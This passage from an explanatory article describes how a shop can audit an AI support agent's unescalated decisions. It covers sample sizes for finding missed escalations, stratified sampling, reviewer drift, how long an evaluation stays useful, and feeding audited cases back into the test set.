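The last row assumes that live requests have the same mix as the shop's test cases, where nearly the whole drop was in repeated claims. Code can find repeated claims in the order database, so the shop can track them separately. The shop can't do this for claims that contradict the order record, because finding them takes judgement.

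The shop could also count the steps that lead to a decision, such as how often the agent opens the claim history. According to InfoQ, Stella Laurenzo did a similar analysis of 234,760 tool calls from Claude Code sessions and found that the agent had shifted from researching first to editing first. Anthropic's account describes matching symptoms but doesn't confirm everything in her report.

An alarm on the number of escalations doesn't show whether a change is good or bad. Escalations would fall from 55 to 47 if a new version missed eight more cases that needed escalating, but also if it missed no more cases and cut needless escalations from 19 to 11. If a version missed eight more cases and needlessly escalated eight others, the total would stay at 55 and the alarm wouldn't sound. Someone has to label live cases to distinguish these changes.

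### Auditing the cases the agent settled alone

The support team already sees every escalation, so the audit has to cover the cases where the agent took no such step. (Relying on the escalated cases would run into the selective labels problem.) With the new version, the agent settles 953 requests a day alone, and 12 of them should have gone to a human. That is 1.26%, so to expect five missed escalations, the shop must label

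5 ÷ 0.0126 ≈ 400 cases.

Reading 400 cases at Husain's pace takes between four and ten hours, which spread over a week is 57 cases a day. Five misses in 400 cases give an estimate of 12 a day, but the true number could plausibly be from 4 to 28. The old version missed 4 a day, which averages fewer than two in 400 cases. One audit can therefore suggest that something is wrong, but several are needed to measure how much worse the agent has become.

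If the batch contains only cases the agent settled alone, the labeller can work out the agent's decision before she makes her own, so the shop should include some cases that the agent escalated.

The shop could instead check a larger share of the risky cases. Suppose code picks out 100 of the day's 953 settled cases, based on the sum and the customer's history, and these contain 9 of the 12 misses. If the shop takes half of its 400 cases from this group and half from the rest, it can expect to find about 19 misses instead of 5. To estimate the total, it must weight each group's miss rate by the group's size. The estimate becomes only slightly more precise, with a standard error of about four misses a day instead of five, because most of the uncertainty comes from the few misses among the other 853 cases.

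A change of labeller can look like a change in the agent. At micro1, one reviewer flagged critical failures in 5.0% of interviews and another in 2.0%, but the second reviewer scored overall quality more strictly. When he joined in May, the average quality score stopped rising even though the agent was still improving. Zhang and Esposito recommend keeping at least one reviewer on every batch and having two people score some of the same cases, so the team can measure the difference between them and correct for it.

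They also estimate how long an evaluation stays useful. Their model assumes that an agent's quality drifts at random, so the uncertainty about it grows every week:

useful life in weeks = (*D*² − *P*) ÷ *q*,

where *D* is the size of change that matters to the team, *P* is the variance of the estimate just after the evaluation, and *q* is the variance that each further week adds. For micro1's agent, with *D* set to the largest change that followed any of its updates, this came to about five weeks. The figure is very uncertain because it depends on a few sudden shifts, and another agent could drift faster or slower. As a starting point, a monthly audit seems reasonable for the shop, with an extra one after each release.

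### Returning audited cases to the labelled set

Audited cases can keep the labelled set close to current traffic. After each audit, the shop could do the following:

1. Have a second person label every miss and every doubtful case independently.
2. Save each chosen case with the database as it stood at the moment of the decision, and remove the customer's personal details.
3. Write a partner for each miss that differs in the one fact that decides the label.
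4. Add a random selection of the correctly settled cases and retire some of the oldest ordinary ones.
5. Put some of the new cases in the hidden part of the set.
6. Run the current version of the agent on the updated set, so that the next version has a fair score to beat.

A team needs to save the background data for each test case before that data expires. When Barton's team at Datadog wanted to add the missing background data to its early test cases, some of it had expired. The team had to discard many of the cases, and its collection shrank by 35%.

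Datadog now turns customers' feedback on the agent's investigations into labelled cases, which Barton says increased the rate of new cases about tenfold. The agent helps write the labels, and a person checks those with low confidence scores. This works well for faults that customers notice, but it would rarely add the shop's missed escalations to the set, so the shop still needs the random audit.

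Sometimes the shop has to change the test as well as add the case. If one of the five misses involves the customer who sent her photograph two hours late, restoring the database won't reproduce the error. The test also has to make the simulated customer pause or move the clock forward, so that the software deletes the agent's reasoning as it did in the live conversation.
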